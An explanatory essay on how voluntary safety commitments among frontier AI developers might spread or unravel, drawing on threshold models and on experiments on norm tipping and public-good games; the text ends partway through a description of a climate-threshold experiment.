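# Tipping points in voluntary safety commitments among frontier AI developers

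## What it means for a safety commitment to tip

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Many of their safety promises are voluntary commitments, meaning public pledges to follow a practice that no law requires. A developer might promise to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to delay a release until certain safeguards work. Keeping such a promise takes time and money, which a rival that makes no promise saves. Whether a commitment lasts therefore depends partly on what other companies do.

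Social scientists say that a practice tips when it starts to spread by itself. The tipping point is the level of adoption beyond which the remaining actors gain by adopting, and a critical mass is the smallest group whose adoption carries a population past that point. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to develop the idea in the 1970s, applied it to everyday behavior such as applause, jaywalking and attendance at faculty seminars, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*. Frontier AI has fewer actors than most of these cases, so a single company's decision can determine whether a safety commitment tips.

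### How many frontier developers there are

The number of frontier developers depends on how "frontier" is defined. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, credits the United States with three "frontier champions" and China with a changing group of dozens. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on the industry from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The Institute chose them in April, partly from a leaderboard of model quality and partly to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek although the company had no model in the top ten at the time.

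California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, defines frontier developers by computing power instead. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a frontier developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large" one also has annual revenue above $500 million. A reasonable rough count for December 2026 is three companies at the front and about ten close enough to matter. Chinese companies are the hardest to count.

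### Signing, publishing, following and being expected to follow

A company that "has committed" to a safety practice may only have signed a pledge. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight. Six had published no such framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish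 frameworks.

Publishing a safety framework can also mean different things, because frameworks contain different promises. All twelve in METR's survey describe safeguards for releasing a model, but only eight set out conditions for halting a model's development.

It is harder to see whether a company then follows its framework, because most of the relevant work happens inside the company. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, but even a well-written framework doesn't prove what a company does. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies report about themselves. It found that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed enough from the companies' commercial conduct that it called stated commitments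 an unreliable guide to practice.

A practice is expected when other companies, customers, investors or officials treat its absence as a failing that needs explaining. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, distinguish conventions, such as which side of a crowded pavement to walk on, from norms, which a group often backs with actual or possible punishment. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, count everything from prison to frowns and gossip as punishment. Mistral received the lowest score of the nine companies in the 2026 index, which is a kind of sanction, but one a company can withstand. A contract lost over a missing framework would be stronger evidence that customers expect one.

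Some of what was voluntary is now required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). California still lets these companies design their own risk practices, with public bodies checking their claims, so they keep wide discretion over how much their frameworks promise.

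These distinctions matter for tipping because companies respond to what they can observe, and signatures and documents are public. If five companies publish commitments but only two follow them, a sixth that is waiting for others to act first may count all five.

### Six companies and their thresholds

The standard model of such waiting comes from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) asked when a crowd turns into a riot. He gave each person a threshold, the proportion of the group they must see join before they join too. At that point, the benefits of joining start to seem greater to them than the drawbacks. Some people have a threshold of zero and will riot alone.

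Six imaginary companies, A to F, are each deciding whether to let outside experts test every model before release. A company's threshold is the number of other companies that must already allow this testing before it will.

Suppose six companies have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Company A adopts the commitment without waiting for anyone. B needs one other company to have adopted, so it joins next. C then sees two adopters and joins, and so on until F, which waits for all five of its rivals, joins and all six have adopted.

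If B is slightly more cautious and wants two others to adopt first instead of one, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5. A still adopts, but B and C each need two adopters and see only one, so adoption stops at a single company. The average threshold rises only from 2.5 to about 2.7.

Granovetter's own version had a hundred people in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99. All of them riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, one person breaks a window while the other ninety-nine watch. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a demented troublemaker among them, though the two crowds are nearly identical. He also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve, keeping the average at 25 and gradually widening the spread. The riot grew slowly to about six people, then jumped to nearly a hundred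 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general rule that adoption reaches everyone only if, at each level short of full adoption, more actors are willing to act at that level than have already acted. In the altered line-up, the rule fails right after A adopts, because no other company has a threshold of one or less.

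A gap like this is easy to close. If any second company takes up outside testing for its own reasons, perhaps because a big customer insists, the companies waiting for two adopters will join, and the rest will follow. The critical mass is two, since a single adopter brings in no other company. A group that keeps to a new practice whatever the others do is called a committed minority, and in this industry it needs only two members to bring in everybody.

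A practice can have strong support and still never start. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group whose members would all act as soon as one other person did. If nobody has a threshold of zero, meaning a willingness to act first, they all wait forever. Discussion of pausing AI development has been somewhat similar. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a slowdown, provided that several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together, and no company had committed to going first. This is a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only while named others do the same, and it amounts to a publicly announced threshold. Announcing the threshold helps rivals plan, but a slowdown still requires either one company with a threshold of zero or several companies acting at the same moment.

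When Macy and Evtushenko let the people in their simulations act slightly at random, single gaps in the thresholds mattered much less, and some groups began to act even without an instigator. The effect grew with group size, so six companies can expect less help from chance than a crowd can.

### Running the model backwards

In Granovetter's basic version, nobody who has joined ever leaves. He mentions the opposite case only briefly, as a "reverse bandwagon" in which some departures set off others. *Threshold Models*, a 2009 textbook chapter, gives an example with ten people in which participation can fall as well as rise. If they expect five participants, the number climbs to seven, then eight, then nine, where it stays because the tenth person will never join. If they expect three, it drops to two, then one, then zero. Four is the tipping point between these outcomes.

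Unravelling is a sequence in which one actor's exit or weaker rule gives the next a reason to do likewise. Suppose the six companies with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 all use outside testers. Then A, which started the practice, stops for good, perhaps because new owners want faster releases. F needs five others and now has only four, so it stops too. That leaves E with three of the four it needs, so E stops. D, C and B then stop in turn for the same reason, so A's exit ends the practice at all six companies.

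The effect of a departure depends on which company leaves. If F had left first, the other five would have kept the commitment, because none of them needed F. If C had left first, F, E and D would have followed, leaving only A and B. The departure of the company that looked most committed does the most damage.

The six companies could instead have thresholds of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2. All of them again use outside testers, and a company with a threshold of zero again stops. The remaining five all continue, because each still sees four others using outside testers and none needs more than two. Even if the three most willing companies stopped, the other three would continue.

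A count of adopters beforehand would have been six out of six in both industries. Industries with equal adoption can differ greatly in stability, so a full list of signatures is weak evidence that a promise would survive one defection. A company that kept its rule after a rival had dropped the same one would be better evidence.

The simple count also assumes that every company watches every other equally. Granovetter relaxed this assumption by counting friends double. Suppose a man will join a riot once half the crowd has joined, and 48 of 100 people are rioting. By the simple count, he stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends and 15 of those friends are rioting, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. A developer that watches mainly its closest competitor may likewise act, or decline to, because of what that one company does.

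Some thresholds are shares of a group, so who counts as a member also matters. A developer that waits for half its rivals waits for one company in a field of three and for four in a field of nine. In another example from *Threshold Models*, two thirds of a population take part and an eighth never would. If those holdouts are excluded from the group, participation among the rest rises to 100%, mostly because people change their minds when they see a higher share. What an American company does could therefore depend on whether it includes Chinese developers in the comparison.

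### The prisoners' dilemma and the tipping game

Thresholds describe how a company responds to other companies, but they don't explain why. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, offers two quite different explanations.

In a prisoners' dilemma, each actor does better by not contributing, however many others contribute. Suppose outside testing delays a model by two months and the benefit, greater public trust in AI, goes to all six developers alike. A company that skips the tests still benefits from the trust its rivals' testing creates, and it gains a two-month lead over them. Economists call this free riding. Each company does better by skipping whether none or all of the other five test, so all six skip, although each would prefer everyone testing to nobody testing. Early volunteers cannot tip the rest into testing, because no company has a threshold,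 a number of participants that would persuade it to join, that the group can reach.

In a tipping game, a participant gains from contributing only once enough others contribute. For example, large customers might like to see outside test results but be unable to insist on them while only one developer has any. That developer loses two months and gains nothing. Once four developers have results, customers can refuse to buy from the other two, and testing becomes the profitable choice. Either nobody tests or everybody does, and both outcomes are stable. The better the new practice is, the sooner it tips. Ye and Zino give the example of a person with five neighbours, two of whom have switched to something new. That person gains by switching only if the new practice is worth more than one and a half times the old one.

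In a tipping game, a temporary push can be enough to establish a practice, because companies then gain by keeping it. In a prisoners' dilemma, companies return to their old behavior when the push ends, unless something permanently changes what they gain and lose. Partial cooperation may still hold in some situations through a stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

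Other people's expectations can change what a developer gains or loses by adopting a safety practice. In rational-choice theories of norms, as Leibo and colleagues summarise them, punishment changes the game so that cooperation in a prisoners' dilemma becomes stable. The pressure to adopt a practice may also grow as more developers adopt it. If only one of six developers publishes test results, nobody asks the others for theirs, but if five do, the sixth is expected to explain why it hasn't. A practice that began as a prisoners' dilemma could therefore become a tipping game.

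Granovetter doubted that the prisoners' dilemma describes crowds well, because the usual version assumes that everyone has the same preferences and decides at the same time. Both objections apply to frontier developers, which differ widely and announce their policies months apart. But his own model takes thresholds as given, and outsiders can't determine a company's threshold from what it publishes.

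Two empirical questions remain. The first is how many companies must adopt a safety practice before the rest are expected to do the same. The often-quoted figure of 25% comes from laboratory experiments with groups of people. The second is what undoes a commitment once companies have made it.

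## Two laboratory experiments on how norms tip

The best-known source of the 25% figure is an online game in which strangers earned money by giving the same name to a picture of a face. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used the game in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* to find out how large a minority must be to replace a name that everyone else already uses. *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports a larger experiment in which people paid a penalty for choosing differently from others. The tipping point ranged from 23% to 43%, depending on what participants could gain or lose.

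### Naming a face

Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten separate groups. Each group had 20 to 30 members, counting the people the researchers planted. The game showed everyone the same picture of a person in every round. It paired members at random, and both players typed a name for that person. Each player earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they differed, though nobody's winnings could fall below zero. The players then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to another partner, never knowing which member of the group they were playing with.

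Each of the ten groups settled on a single name, though nobody had asked them to, because players earned more by using the name their next partner was likely to use.

Some of the players were confederates, who posed as ordinary participants but followed the researchers' instructions. Once a group had settled on a name, its confederates all began typing the same new one, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the end of the game. The new name was no better or worse than the old one, and a confederate had no more influence than any other player. The researchers varied the size of this committed minority from group to group.

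The researchers ran five trials, each with one group whose minority was below the predicted tipping point of about 25% and another whose minority was at or above it. All five smaller minorities failed, even the largest, at 21%. By the final round, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players in these groups were using the new name. All five larger minorities succeeded. Those of 25% to 27% had won over between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players by the end, and one of 31% had won over all of them.

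In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. This is less surprising in a small group, where each person is a large share of the total. In a group of 24, adding a sixth confederate raises the minority from 21% to 25%. The experiment had only ten groups, none with a minority between those two figures, so it gives a range for the critical mass rather than an exact value.

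### Why a quarter was enough

A player who knew how many people were using each name would gain by switching only if more than half were using the new one. The tipping point was therefore about half of the group, and 25% was the critical mass that could bring the group to that point.

Memory explains the gap between the two figures. In the model that Centola and colleagues used, players don't know how common each name is, so they type whichever name came up most often in the recent meetings they remember. When the researchers compared this rule with participants' actual choices, a memory of roughly nine to thirteen meetings fitted best and correctly predicted about 80% of them.

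Suppose players remember their last twelve meetings, so they switch to the new name after seeing it in at least seven of them. If confederates make up 25% of the group, a player will meet a confederate in three of those twelve meetings on average, but by chance will meet one in seven or more about 1.4% of the time. With confederates at 21%, this will happen only about 0.5% of the time. Each convert then exposes other players to the new name, which makes the next conversion more likely. When converts are rare, the majority wins each one back before many more appear, but when they are slightly more common, they accumulate until the group abandons the old name. In simulations with a thousand players, this tipping point came when confederates made up about 24% of the group.

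Longer memories make lucky runs rarer, so tipping the norm takes a larger minority. The required minority was about 40% when the simulated players remembered a hundred meetings. It was much smaller, though still above 10%, when they remembered only four.

The size of the minority needed also depends on which name the players prefer. When the simulated players valued the new name twice as much as the old one, a committed minority of less than 10% could make it the norm. A larger minority could do so even when the players valued the old name twice as much. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not "a universal value for changing social conventions", and they note that people outside the laboratory may have emotional attachments to established behavior that their participants lacked.

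The answer also depends on how long researchers are willing to wait. In the 2018 model, the committed minority always wins eventually, because its members never give up and everyone else sometimes changes. Below the critical mass, this takes so long that the old convention is effectively stable. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports later simulations in which committed members moved around a network and met new neighbors. Given enough time, the new convention took over in most set-ups, and movement sped this up more than any other factor. The simulated committed members never give up, so the result is a poor guide to how long a real minority would last.

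### Estimates from 10% to 43%

Before 2018, estimates of the critical mass ranged from 10% to 40%. Centola and colleagues trace the 10% figure to simulations of language by Xie and colleagues (2011). Speakers in such simulations pick at random among the words they have heard, so even a rare word has some chance of spreading from the start. Players in the naming game mostly chose the most common name they remembered, which gave a new name less chance of spreading. No minority in the experiment was as small as 10%, but minorities of 20% failed to change the norm.

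The higher figures come from studies of women in organizations. Kanter (1977) and Dahlerup (1988) suggested that conventions about gender in corporate leadership begin to shift when women make up about 30% of a group, and Grey (2006) suggested a figure closer to 40%. These were hypotheses drawn from observation. Researchers can't vary the number of women on a company's board while holding everything else constant, the way Centola's team varied the number of confederates.

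Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed research on how norms and behavior spread through networks. They found critical masses between 10% and 43%, with an average of 24% in models and 27% in empirical studies. Only twelve articles had results they could use to compare thresholds. They counted a change as tipping only if a practice spread from less than half of the population to more than half. Practices that no minority could establish would therefore not affect the average, so it is little help in estimating how often a 25% minority succeeds.

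Public discussion has often dropped these qualifications. In a 2023 essay, *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, James Özden called the naming experiment's methods neat but said that others had wildly over-extrapolated from it, according to an online commentary with the same title as the paper, *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*.

On contested questions, some people may not be swayed by how many others support a position. Everall and colleagues describe a survey by Janas and colleagues (2024) that asked 4,086 people in the United States for their threshold, the smallest share of others who would have to support affirmative action before they would too. The answers clustered at the extremes, which suggests that many people would support or oppose the policy whatever others did. Efferson and colleagues (2020) concluded from their models that campaigners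 facing such a population may do better to recruit people with moderate thresholds than the most eager. The most eager would have joined anyway, and undecided people learn little from seeing them join.

Shymanski and colleagues report that Ashery and colleagues (2025) found that groups of language models also form shared conventions without instruction, and that committed minorities can overturn them. Those models were playing a coordination game too, so the finding adds little evidence about how their developers would behave.

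### A penalty for going first

In the naming game, nobody had a reason to prefer either name. People who want to change a norm usually think the new practice is better, and they often suffer for adopting it early. Andreoni and colleagues built both features into their experiment, which involved 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, in 54 groups, with six groups in each of nine conditions. The groups had 20 members, except in one condition, where they had ten.

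In each round, the experimenters paired the players at random, and every player chose blue or green. At the start, all players earned more by choosing blue. From the second round on, each player who still preferred blue had a 10% chance per round of permanently switching to preferring green. On average, most of a group preferred green by round 8, and more than 90% did by the last several of the 31 rounds. Everyone knew these odds, so players had good reason to believe that others' preferences had changed too.

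An early draft, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017), gives the payoffs. In the baseline condition, a player earned 30 units for choosing the preferred color and 20 for the other, with each unit worth three cents. If two partners chose different colors, each lost four units for every group member who had chosen the opposite color to theirs. In a group of 20, the first person to choose green when everyone else chooses blue earns 30 units but loses 76, ending the round 46 units down. Their partner loses only four units, because only one person chose green.

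Each additional green player lowers the penalty for choosing green and raises the penalty for choosing blue. To find the point at which green becomes the better choice, let f be the share of the other players who choose green. Let p be the largest possible penalty, which falls on someone who moves alone. A green player meets a blue player with probability 1 − f and then pays (1 − f)p, so the expected penalty is (1 − f)²p. For a blue player, it is f²p. Let b be the extra reward for choosing the preferred color. For someone who prefers green, choosing green pays once b exceeds the difference between the two expected penalties, which simplifies to (1 − 2f)p. Solving for f gives the formula that Andreoni and colleagues use:

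tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

In the baseline, b is 30 − 20 = 10 and p is 19 × 4 = 76, so the threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × 10/76, or 43%. A second condition raised the reward for green to 50 units for players who preferred it, which raised b to 30 and lowered the threshold to 30%. A third condition kept the original rewards but cut the penalty to one unit per person, which lowered p to 19. The formula then gives 23.7%, which the researchers label 23%. In a group of 20, a player would need to see nine others choosing green in the baseline, six with the higher reward and five with the lower penalty.

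None of the six baseline groups changed to green, although nearly everyone in them preferred it by the end. All six groups with a 30% threshold changed, as did five of the six with a 23% threshold. With only six groups per condition, the one failure at 23% doesn't suggest that the lower threshold was harder to reach.

These percentages are the level of adoption at which an ordinary player who wants change gains by joining in, whereas Centola's 25% was the size of a group that would never give in. Andreoni's groups had no confederates, so someone had to choose to go first and accept the loss.

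The researchers' explanation is that some players expect their own example to bring change forward. In their model, a player who expects to speed up the change by several rounds will accept a bigger loss now. By their formula, a baseline player would move first only if they expected to speed up the change by almost seven rounds. At the 30% threshold, about one and a half rounds would be enough. The researchers estimated that players expected to speed up the change by 1.7 rounds on average, which makes willing first movers common at 30% and rare at 43%. Groups should therefore change almost every time when the threshold is below about 35%, and almost never when it is much higher.

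That prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the conditions that varied the threshold. Andreoni and colleagues also estimated players' expectations from half of their conditions and used them to accurately predict behavior in the rest. They report that their model also predicts the outcome in all ten of Centola's groups. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in games like these, where experimenters set the rewards and penalties and so know them exactly.

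### Polls, rewards and self-imposed penalties

In one condition, the players themselves set the penalty that their partner would face if the two chose different colors. Each round, they could set it at one, four or seven units for each person on the other side. If everyone had chosen one unit, the threshold would have been the same as in the 23% condition. The penalties they chose raised it to 40% on average, and only one of six groups changed.

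Many players who preferred green helped keep blue the norm by punishing green while they were still choosing blue. Their average penalty was 3.12 units per person, compared with 2.74 among players who preferred blue, a difference that could be due to chance. According to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a column about the published study, the players who preferred green wanted to avoid the costs of an attempted transition. Players who had just suffered a large loss from a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty.

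The other five conditions kept the 43% threshold at which every baseline group had failed, and changed something else.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
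| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leaders | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

These counts come from the 2020 working paper. For the poll and the public information together, VoxEU reports ten of twelve rather than the nine shown here. The abstract of the published article confirms the main findings, including that a shared understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups.

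In round 14, when about three quarters of the players could be expected to prefer green, the poll asked which color they would like the group to choose from then on. Everyone saw the totals before making their next choice. Voting was anonymous and cost nothing, but players who preferred green voted for it only 67% of the time, according to the 2017 draft, and on average the vote split almost evenly. In the one group that failed to change, only 35% voted for green although more than 75% preferred it. The researchers suspect that some players doubted the majority would be large enough and voted for blue to avoid a costly period of disagreement. A poll can therefore underestimate support for a change and still help bring it about.

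When players had public information, the instructions included what most people in earlier groups had preferred in each round, so players could judge when support for green was likely to be widespread. Like the poll, this information gave players a reason to expect that others would switch at about the same time, without changing anyone's payoffs.

The reward went to the four people who had chosen the winning color for longest. It produced a cluster of early movers in all six groups, but only three groups crossed the threshold. The reward attracted people who were already fairly willing to take risks, and did little to persuade the more cautious players whose support the early movers needed next. In the three groups that failed, players earned an average of 15.7 units a round, below the 19.9 units in the baseline, where hardly anyone tried to change the norm.

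Half of the smaller groups also changed, since each person who switched made up a larger share of the group. But the three that changed spent a long time divided between the two colors, and their members averaged only 13.7 units a round, compared with 19.8 in the small groups that stayed blue. A successful transition can therefore leave the people who go through it worse off, at least over the 31 rounds of this game.

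Faster feedback, which showed players the group's totals immediately instead of one round late as in the baseline, helped least. It made players who preferred green less likely to choose it while it was still rare, probably because it reminded them each round that almost everyone was sticking with blue. If the same holds for companies, a running public count of adopters could discourage adoption while the count is low.

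The ranking of these measures is less certain than it may look in the table. If the poll and the smaller groups were equally effective, a result at least as lopsided as the poll's five successes to the smaller groups' three would still occur about a quarter of the time. The difference between the poll and the baseline, five successes to none, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Across all conditions, the people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than the others. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in groups where the change succeeded. Personal conviction seems to have mattered to them, but it is a less dependable motive in a company that answers to shareholders.

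### From twenty strangers to six companies

In a group of six companies, one company makes up 17% and two make up 33%, so if the 25% result applied literally, tipping the group would take two. In a field of three leading companies, it would take one. Chance also matters more in small groups and over short periods. When Centola and colleagues simulated groups of 24 for about as long as their real games lasted, the outcome was uncertain for minorities between 20% and 30%.

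All participants in these experiments had equal influence. The naming game paired them at random, and the penalties in the color game depended on how many people had chosen each color, not on who had chosen it. Among frontier developers, the market leader's decision to adopt or refuse a commitment could have as much influence as the decisions of several smaller companies. Everall and colleagues note that people who will never switch can stop a practice from spreading, especially when they are the first contacts of whoever introduced it.

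Anonymity removed most of the tools that companies would use. A player couldn't offer to switch if a particular rival did, remember who had broken a promise, or explain a decision. Six companies that know one another can make conditional commitments, which might let them move together without waiting for a critical mass. The success of the poll suggests that even a crude way of signaling intentions can help. But companies that know who went first can also exploit that company, which was impossible in the naming game.

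Centola's confederates were instructed never to give in. A company's commitment lasts only as long as its managers and owners support it, and a long period as the only adopter strains that support. Andreoni's volunteers are a closer comparison to companies. In the baseline groups, up to three players at a time tried green, and every attempt failed. Three players are 15% of a group of 20, about the same share as one company in six.

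The most important difference is that players in the experiments could not free ride, as a developer can when its rivals test their models and it does not. Both experiments are coordination games, in which a person does badly by choosing differently from the majority. A player who kept choosing blue after most of the group had switched to green gained nothing from the others' switch and was penalized for disagreeing.

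Andreoni's formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that adopting a practice costs a company 10 units instead of earning it 10, and that the largest penalty is still 76. Then b is −10, and the threshold rises from 43% to 57%, so a minority is no longer enough. In a group of six, a company would wait for three of its five rivals to adopt. If the cost were greater than the largest penalty, the threshold would be above 100%, and the company would not join however many rivals did. This calculation leaves out any extra profit from rivals' restraint, because the game doesn't include it.

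Experiments that allow free riding also suggest a tipping point above half. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) studied 2,591 people in Honduran villages who played a contribution game in groups of five. Groups were very likely to finish with high contributions if about 60% of members contributed generously early on. The early majority may not have caused the later cooperation, since some groups may have had more generous members.

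## A five-player experiment on when contributing pays

Players in the naming and color games could not free ride. In *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2017) had groups of five vote on whether to play a prisoners' dilemma, which rewarded free riding, or a tipping game, which did not. Each group then played the game that won. In one version of the experiment, half of the groups never left the dilemma, although groups that did leave earned more. Their 2015 working paper of the same title gives the payoffs and results in detail.

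### Payoffs and the tipping point

In each round, every player either contributed to a shared project or held back. In the dilemma, contributing cost 5 tokens and paid 2 tokens to each of the five players, including the contributor. A contribution therefore left the contributor 3 tokens worse off and the other four players 8 tokens better off in total.

The tipping game changed who received the benefit. Contributors still earned 2 tokens for every contribution, but players who held back earned nothing from them. The researchers tested a cheaper version, in which contributing cost 5 tokens as in the dilemma, and a costlier one, in which it cost 7. In all three games, every player also received 5 tokens a round so that nobody could lose money. A player's earnings depended on how many of the other four contributed:

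| Game and choice | 0 others | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Dilemma: hold back | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Cheaper tipping game: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Cheaper tipping game: hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Costlier tipping game: contribute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Costlier tipping game: hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

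In the dilemma, a player always earns 3 tokens more by not contributing. In the tipping games, contributing becomes the better choice once enough others contribute: two in the cheaper game and three in the costlier one.

A formula gives the same answer for other payoffs. Let b be the benefit that each contribution brings to every contributor, and c the cost of contributing. Let d be the extra cost of contributing in the tipping game, and α (alpha) the benefit that each contribution brings to a player who holds back. If m other players contribute, a player who joins them earns b(m + 1) − c − d, and a player who holds back earns αm, leaving aside the fixed 5 tokens. Contributing pays when m is greater than the tipping point, τ (tau):

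τ = (c + d − b)/(b − α)

The numerator is what a player loses by contributing alone, and the denominator is how much each additional contributor improves the case for joining in. Both games have b = 2, c = 5 and α = 0. In the game with d = 0, τ is 1.5, so a player needs two other contributors. In the game with d = 2, τ rises to 2.5, so a player needs three.

The experiment kept α at zero, but raising it far enough turns the tipping game back into a dilemma. In the cheaper game, τ passes 4 when α passes 1.25. Each player has only four partners, so contributing never pays once players who hold back get more than about 63% of the benefit that contributors get. In the costlier game, the limit is about 38%. In the dilemma itself, α equals b, so additional contributors don't make contributing more attractive, and there is no tipping point.

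### What the groups chose

Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 300 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and ran three treatments with 20 groups each. In two of them, groups voted on whether to play the dilemma or one version of the tipping game. They voted four times and played the winning game for five rounds after each vote. Players could see how each of the others had voted and what they had contributed, but knew one another only by number.

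All 20 groups that could choose the cheaper tipping game had done so by the second vote. Eleven picked it at the first vote and kept it. The other nine started with the dilemma, contributed only 21% of the time, and switched at the next vote. Players in the tipping game contributed 99% of the time in the first five rounds and 100% after that.

The costlier tipping game was harder to choose because it paid at most 8 tokens a round, while the dilemma paid 10 if everyone contributed. Only 11% of players voted for the tipping game at first, and all 20 groups began with the dilemma.

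| Rounds | Groups in the dilemma | Their contributions | Their tokens per round | Groups in the tipping game | Their contributions | Their tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 20 | 39% | 7.0 | 0 | – | – |
| 6–10 | 18 | 24% | 6.2 | 2 | 90% | 7.2 |
| 11–15 | 16 | 26% | 6.3 | 4 | 90% | 7.1 |
| 16–20 | 11 | 10% | 5.5 | 9 | 94% | 7.5 |

Contributions in the dilemma fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the twentieth. In the tipping game, every group that played it reached full contributions by the end of each set of five rounds. Yet ten groups never tried the tipping game, and an eleventh tried it and then returned to the dilemma.

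### Why early success trapped groups

In the first five rounds, groups in the dilemma earned an average of 7 tokens a round, only one token less than the most they could earn in the costlier tipping game. A group that did better than average could still hope for 10 tokens, and had little reason to switch unless it foresaw the coming decline. Barrett and Dannenberg found that the more a group had contributed in the dilemma, the more likely it was to choose the dilemma again. Groups that cooperated poorly learned sooner that they needed a different game.

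Many players blamed their partners instead of the payoffs. In the groups that never tried the tipping game, 82% of players said they would recommend the dilemma to newcomers. In a typical answer, a player wished the newcomers "a more cooperative group than the one I had". Among players whose groups had tried the tipping game, 74% recommended it.

The groups that switched may have had more capable members, so the comparison doesn't prove that the others would have gained by switching. Players who voted for the dilemma but lost the vote provide better evidence. In the last five rounds, they earned 7.3 tokens a round in the tipping game, while those who won the vote and played the dilemma earned 5.6.

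To switch, groups had to be disappointed with the dilemma and believe that the tipping game would work. Public voting helped create that belief. A vote for the tipping game makes sense only for someone who plans to contribute, so the two outvoted players can infer from three such votes that three others will probably contribute. Three contributions are enough to make joining worthwhile even in the costlier version.

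In the third treatment, groups had to play the dilemma and the costlier tipping game for five rounds each before their first vote. Without votes to signal what players intended, 5 of the 20 groups failed to coordinate in the tipping game. None of those five later voted for the tipping game, though they contributed only 8% of the time in the dilemma. The other 15 chose it at least once. Favorable payoffs can therefore fail to establish a practice if nobody knows what the others plan to do, and a failed first attempt can discourage a group from trying again.

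Barrett and Dannenberg see a similar reluctance in the history of oil pollution. Tankers used to flush oily ballast water into the sea, and for more than fifty years governments tried to limit the discharges directly, which was cheap in theory but hard to monitor. In the 1970s they turned to MARPOL, a treaty that makes tankers keep oil and ballast water apart. The new design was expensive and left less room for cargo, but ports could turn away ships that lacked it. Once enough ports required the design, owners gained by adopting it, and virtually all tankers now comply. We can't know how direct limits would have fared with another fifty years, but the case shows that a more expensive rule can spread further when those who ignore it lose something.

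### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in the tipping game could work out exactly how many contributors they needed, but people trying to prevent a disaster often can't. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied groups that knew a danger threshold existed but not exactly where it was. This threshold is the total effort a group needs to avert a disaster, not the number of others an actor waits for before joining in.

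The experiment had 500 students in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five treatments. Two of the treatments came from the researchers' 2012 study. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the danger threshold, every player lost €15.

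In one treatment, the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player, and everyone knew it. In the other four, a computerized wheel picked the threshold from a range centered on 150 after the players had contributed. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

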